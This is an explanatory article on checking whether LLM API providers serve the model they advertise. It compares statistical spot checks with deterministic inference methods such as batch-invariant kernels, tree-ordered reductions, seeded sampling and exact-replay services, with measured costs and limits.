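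Groq's endpoint scored between the BF16 copy and the one with an FP8 cache, which fits its advertised near-BF16 precision. SiliconFlow's scored close to the FP8 copy, which also fits the precision it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more.

Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation. Karvonen and colleagues didn't repeat the test with a matching template, so it's unknown how much deviation would remain. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 audit by choosing the template that matched the providers' token counts, and DeepInfra passed. The audits were more than a year apart, so DeepInfra's service may have changed, but the template alone could account for the different results.

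These checks cost little to run and work well for finding honest mistakes, such as a wrong template. They offer little protection against a dishonest provider, which can see the temperature of every request. It could serve the advertised model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at all other temperatures, where most customers' requests probably are. The auditor would never see the substitute, however often she repeated the check.

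A seed setting that works at every temperature would remove this loophole. Customers could include a seed in their ordinary requests and save the answers, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor could then check any logged request later. The provider would have to choose which model to serve before knowing which answers an auditor will check.

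## Can deterministic inference remove the problem?

Deterministic inference can remove numerical noise from an audit if the auditor runs the same software as the provider on the same kind of hardware. She can then require the endpoint's answer to match her own exactly, and an honest provider will pass every time. The main open-source serving programs now have deterministic modes, and newer methods have greatly reduced the computational overhead, but few commercial endpoints seem to offer deterministic inference.

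### Keeping the order of addition fixed

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. In his 2025 post for Thinking Machines, Horace He explains how to write such kernels for the three operations with long sums.

For RMSNorm, the kernel always computes a token's whole sum on one core. This leaves many cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

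The simplest way to make matrix multiplication batch-invariant is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size, with the same tile size and tensor-core instruction and no split-K. In He's tests, this was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, and the gap was larger with very small batches, which leave most of each tile empty. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown with the same kernels. On an H100, cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second, while the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion.

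Attention is harder, because a kernel that never splits a long conversation can be very slow. Always cutting the conversation into the same number of pieces doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the kernel makes four pieces. When the server processes token 1,000 on its own, each piece has 250 tokens. If it reads 1,004 tokens of the same text at once, each piece has 251, so the kernel groups the sum for token 1,000 differently.

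He solves this by fixing the size of the pieces and letting their number vary. With 256 tokens per piece, the cuts always come after tokens 256, 512, 768 and so on. A conversation of 1,000 tokens has three full pieces and one of 232. The server also has to store the new tokens' keys and values next to the cached ones before the kernel starts, so that the kernel doesn't add up the two groups separately.

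With such a kernel, a server computes the same numbers for a token whether it generates the text token by token or processes it all at once. An auditor can therefore score a finished answer in a single pass and expect the numbers to match those from generation exactly.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

To test the kernels, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. vLLM's ordinary kernels produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

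All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

No text made up more than 7.8% of the answers, so an auditor who compared two random answers from this server and required an exact match would wrongly flag it at least 92% of the time. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

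Thinking Machines measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one GPU took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a deterministic version that used a better attention kernel.

### Deterministic modes in serving programs

LMSYS added a deterministic mode to SGLang in September 2025. It uses some of the Thinking Machines kernels and changes how the server cuts long prompts. In the earlier example of chunked prefill, the length of the first prompt determined where the server cut the second. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens, so the first chunk holds 2,048 tokens of the second prompt in both cases.

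In LMSYS's tests, deterministic mode made generation 24% to 46% slower with two of the three attention kernels, averaging 34%. With the third kernel, generation was up to 55% slower. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The first version didn't support mixture-of-experts models or more than two GPUs, but later versions do.

vLLM's current documentation still describes its batch-invariant mode as a beta feature. An earlier vLLM release required an H100 or a newer NVIDIA GPU. The mode now also works on the A100's generation and on some AMD and Intel chips. vLLM's developers have validated it on a long list of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. When several GPUs share a model, they add their subtotals in a fixed order. The documentation warns that the mode may be slower but gives no figure.

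The guarantee also depends on the code having no bugs. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the developer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that ran the same prompt with and without speculative decoding, with batch invariance switched on. The two outputs should have been identical, but the test sometimes failed on L4 GPUs. An auditor who required identical outputs could have flagged an honest provider that used L4s.

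#### The cost on a busy server

Deterministic modes can slow down a busy server much more than LMSYS's figures suggest. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a mixture-of-experts model on four H100s, at loads up to the highest the ordinary server could handle. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long.

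Part of the difference probably comes from queues. A server that is a third slower may no longer keep up with incoming requests, so customers also wait for their turn. Gond and colleagues found this pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model. SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.2 to 4.6 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds at 18.

#### Checking tokens after generating them

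Gond and colleagues' own method, LLM-42, avoids most of this overhead. The server first generates tokens with its ordinary fast kernels. It then runs a window of recent tokens, for example 64, through the model again in a single pass whose input always has the same shape. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input shape is the same, so the second pass is repeatable.

If the two passes agree, the server sends the tokens to the customer. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, replaces the differing token with the one from the second pass, and continues from there. It also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the second pass, because noise in the old ones could affect later tokens.

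Near ties are rare, so the server seldom has to regenerate tokens. In the worst of eight workloads, it regenerated 11% of them. Requests that don't need determinism skip the second pass. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 without determinism and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode.

With LLM-42, the customer turns on determinism through a setting in the request. This keeps the overhead low, but it also lets the provider see which requests someone might replay, the same loophole that spot checks at temperature 0 have. Making every request deterministic by default would close the loophole but add more overhead.

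*CoRun* (2026) also relies on fixed shapes. Its server pads batches so that ordinary kernels keep repeating the same order of addition.

#### Keeping the fast kernels

Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant on their own. The batch affects the result because the server chooses between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, based on batch size. Detent therefore keeps the server's usual rules for making this choice but fixes the few values through which the batch can influence it. For attention in the Llama model, fixing three values was enough.

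Detent then looks for the fastest permitted values for the provider's typical traffic. With values tuned for each load, the server took only 4% to 17% longer per token than the ordinary server. The values can't change while the server runs, and a set tuned for one type of traffic can be slow for another. In the worst case, mismatched values took 4.2 times as long. A provider may therefore want different values for different customers, and the auditor would have to know which values produced an answer.

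### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't help if the provider splits the model across four GPUs and the auditor uses one. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on tensor parallelism, solve this by arranging every long sum as a fixed tree. With eight partial sums, the order is always

$$((a+b)+(c+d))+((e+f)+(g+h))$$

One GPU computes the whole expression. With two GPUs, each computes one half, and they add the halves at the end. With four, each starts by adding one pair. The grouping never changes, so the rounded result is the same for one, two, four or eight GPUs.

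They tested 12 setups for each competition math problem, combining these four GPU counts with three batch sizes. Qwen3-8B produced 12 different outputs per problem on average with ordinary kernels, 7.9 with batch-invariant ones, and one when they added the tree. The 7.9 average would result if the batch-invariant kernels gave one output each for one and two GPUs but three each for four and eight. On four GPUs, full determinism made generation 22% to 63% slower than ordinary inference.

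Every GPU used the same tree, but the hardware's arithmetic may have differed. Zhang and colleagues tested two GPU types separately and don't claim that the two types produce matching outputs.

### FP32 and different types of GPU

An auditor and a provider with different GPUs can greatly reduce the differences between their outputs by computing in FP32. Yuan and colleagues report that this takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. In their tests on MATH500, outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems across the 12 hardware and batch configurations.

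FP32 makes the noise smaller but doesn't fix the order of addition. With LayerCast, Cooper and colleagues found that the gap between the top two tokens was identical to the last bit at only 2% to 4% of positions when they compared different GPUs. The typical shift was about 0.00002. With the earlier formula and $\rho = 0.1$, the probability of a changed token is

$$p \approx \tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 0.00002 = 0.000001$$

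A 1,000-token answer would then differ about 0.1% of the time. That is good enough for most purposes, but an auditor who checked 1,000 such answers and flagged a provider for any mismatch would have about a 63% chance of flagging an honest one.

Cooper and colleagues designed their own method, ReproFuse, to remove the remaining differences. It also computes in FP32 but uses only the multiply-and-add instructions that work identically on every GPU generation. The shape of the matrices alone determines how the kernel splits a sum, and the kernel always adds the subtotals in the same order. ReproFuse ran 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast because it reads the weights as BF16 and widens them to FP32 inside the core.

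In tests of three models on four benchmarks, an A100, an L40S and an H100 produced different text on only one problem. At one token, the top two candidates were exactly tied on the H100, but one led by 0.000004 on the other GPUs. Cooper and colleagues traced this difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace.

Attention still affected the logprobs. The logprob gap between the top tokens was identical on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4% of positions, but in comparisons with the H100 it was identical at only 9.6%. An auditor with an A100 could therefore require an H100 endpoint to return the same text with few false alarms, but not the same logprobs. The experiments used only NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time. Cooper and colleagues call matching results across manufacturers an open problem.

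| Method | What it fixes | What can still change the result | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | Order of addition for any batch | GPU type and count, software version | 62% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Order of addition, prompt cuts and seeded draws | GPU type and count, software version | 24–55% more time, or 1.6–6.3 times as long under load |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Order of addition, including across GPUs for a given count | GPU type and count, software version | 2.8–10.3 times as long under load |
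| LLM-42 | Shape of the second pass | GPU type and count, software version | 2% less output if one request in 11 needs it |
| Detent | Choice of kernels | GPU type and count, software version, tuned values | 4–17% more time |
| Tree-based kernels | Order of addition for any batch and GPU count | GPU type, software version | 22–63% more time |
| FP32 | Nothing, but it makes rounding errors much smaller | All the usual causes, though rarely enough to change a token | About twice the time and memory |
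| ReproFuse | Order and type of arithmetic in matrix multiplication | Attention on another GPU type | 1.2–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

The costs come from different models, GPUs and loads, so they don't rank the methods precisely.

### Sampling with a seed

At temperatures above 0, the provider and the auditor have to draw the same tokens as well as compute identical logits. If a sampling function uses one stream of random numbers for a whole batch, a request can get different numbers when other requests join the batch.

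SGLang's deterministic mode therefore accepts a separate seed for each request. According to LMSYS, it computes the random numbers for the Gumbel method from this seed with a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input. The same prompt and seed then always produce the same text. According to its documentation, vLLM's batch-invariant mode also produces the same text for the same prompt and seed, and the documentation includes an example at a temperature of 0.7.

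As with Token-DiFR, the auditor also needs the provider's exact sampling code. Cutoffs such as top-p cause no further problems, because with identical logits both machines exclude the same tokens.

### What exact replay can detect

Xin and colleagues write the output of a server as

$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model's code and weights, $D$ the hardware and software, $T$ the tuned values, and $B$ everything that depends on other requests, such as the batch and the cache. Batch invariance means $B$ has no effect, so if the auditor knows the other five inputs and can reproduce them, she must get the same result as the provider. Numerical noise then causes no false positives, however many answers she checks.

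Reinforcement learning needs the same agreement between the program that generates text and the one used for training. Xin and colleagues found that only 1% to 48% of the logprobs matched exactly with ordinary kernels, but all of them matched when both programs used Detent's kernels and values.

Exact replay also makes a test far more sensitive. The earlier experiments by Karvonen and colleagues with Qwen3-30B-A3B give a rough idea, because they measured how often an altered endpoint returned the reference's token when both used the same seed and an H200. If tokens are independent, these rates determine how often a whole answer would pass:

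| Change | Matching tokens | 100 tokens all match | 500 tokens all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
| FP8 cache | 96% | 1.7% | practically never |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.07% | practically never |

Five hundred tokens would reveal the temperature change more than 99% of the time, although Token-DiFR missed it on mixed hardware.

Partial substitution also becomes easier to catch, since a single mismatched answer is enough to reveal it. If the provider diverts 1% of requests to a substitute that never reproduces a long answer exactly, an auditor who replays 300 long answers has a 95% chance of catching the substitution.

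With deterministic inference, a mixed fleet reduces the auditor's ability to detect a substitute model much less than it does in a statistical test. Suppose a provider declares five combinations of hardware and software, and the auditor accepts an answer that matches any of them. This makes a substitute at most five times as likely to pass, which hardly matters if its chance was one in a billion. In a statistical test, one unusual deployment can raise the threshold for every endpoint.

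Replay doesn't show how the provider produced the text. A provider that found a cheaper way to return exactly the same answers would pass, but the customer would still get the output she paid for.

#### A service built on replay

*EigenAI* (February 2026) shows how replay could work as a service. Each request specifies the software container, the GPU type, the driver version, the sampling rules and the seed. The operator runs the model, signs a receipt containing fingerprints of the request and the answer, and publishes the encrypted request and answer.

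For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A committee of verifiers then reruns the request in protected hardware and votes on whether the answer matches byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds vote that it does, the operator loses a deposit. One honest verifier is enough to discover a false answer, but the penalty works properly only if most of the committee is honest.

The same idea works for training. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with companies that fine-tune models for customers, reran 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reproduced every weight exactly.

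### What the provider and the auditor have to do

A provider that wants its answers to be replayable has to declare much more than the model name and GPU, because kernel settings can also change the results. On one small Llama model, Xin and colleagues found that two settings of the same attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 logprobs. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 configurations of the expert kernel all matched the one SGLang uses in deterministic mode. Someone has to run the settings to find out which ones match, because the source code doesn't show it.

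The auditor also needs the exact text that went into the model. The chat template of one Llama model inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran a test across midnight, up to 37.6% of problems diverged for this reason alone. An auditor trying to reproduce an old answer therefore has to use the date of the original request.

Two servers in batch-invariant mode could also give different answers if their vLLM versions differ. In the earlier release, this mode switched off vLLM's own all-reduce software, while the current release keeps it on with a fixed order. The provider could handle such updates by attaching a version label to every answer and keeping each old version available for as long as customers may want to check. During a gradual update, some servers would use the old label and some the new one.

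If the provider uses several types of GPU, it also needs to label the hardware, and the auditor needs access to each type unless both sides use kernels that work across types. This is harder if the fleet includes chips from other manufacturers. Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, need a separate library for vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

An auditor may also be unable to afford the hardware, or the provider may refuse to share its kernels. She could rent a server with the right GPUs, and the provider could supply its software in a form that she can run but not read. She would then have to check that the software runs the advertised weights and doesn't fetch answers from the provider. With a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can replay the answers.

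### Do commercial APIs offer this?

EigenAI promises exact replay, but it is a specialized platform, and the large commercial APIs seem to work differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (June 2026), a paper on tracing AI agents' mistakes, treats hosted models as nondeterministic even at temperature 0. It adds that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting, so a customer can't always request greedy decoding. When Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs, about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints gave varying answers to at least one short prompt at temperature 0.

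A seed parameter alone doesn't make inference deterministic, because it fixes only the random draw. Without batch-invariant kernels, the provider can promise at most that repeated answers will usually be similar. Customers who need a stronger guarantee would have to ask whether it covers the whole computation and how long it lasts.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that providers declare one of three levels: full reproducibility, statistical reproducibility or none. The first level would suit exact replay. The second is too weak for an audit, at least with the proposed thresholds. For ordinary prose, this level accepts an answer if at least 10% of the characters match. Outputs from different providers matched at 11.4% of characters on average. The paper describes this as well below the threshold, but it is above it, so a typical substitute could pass.

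### Are statistical tests still necessary?

The best argument for replacing statistical tests with exact replay is that statistical tests require someone to judge how much deviation to accept, as with the Hugging Face runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B. With exact replay, the provider makes that decision in advance by declaring what it runs. Cost is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2025. If Detent's results hold for other providers, determinism costs less than the price difference between many competing endpoints.

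Model developers have their own reason to improve the software, because mismatches between their training and inference programs can ruin a training run. Early versions were slow. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that exact agreement made reinforcement learning 2.4 times slower. With Detent, generating the training text took 3% longer per token, and a complete training step took at most 18% longer.

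Karvonen and colleagues argue the opposite, since their tests detect 4-bit weights without changes to the provider's kernels. Spot checks at temperature 0 need no help from the provider. A provider that secretly serves a cheaper model has little reason to adopt a system that would expose it, so auditors can't wait for voluntary adoption. They also still need statistical tests for closed models.

Exact replay is therefore better when a customer can require it by contract, and statistical tests are better for checking a market of providers who have not agreed to replay. The contract should cover every request, or at least keep the provider from predicting which ones the customer will replay.

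Even under such a contract, a statistical score is useful when an answer fails to match, because an equality test gives the same result whether one token changed or the provider served a completely different model. The auditor can run the failed answers through her reference in a single pass and look at the size of each disagreement. An outdated driver would probably change a few tokens at near ties, while 4-bit weights would change about one token in 14 and cause some much larger disagreements.
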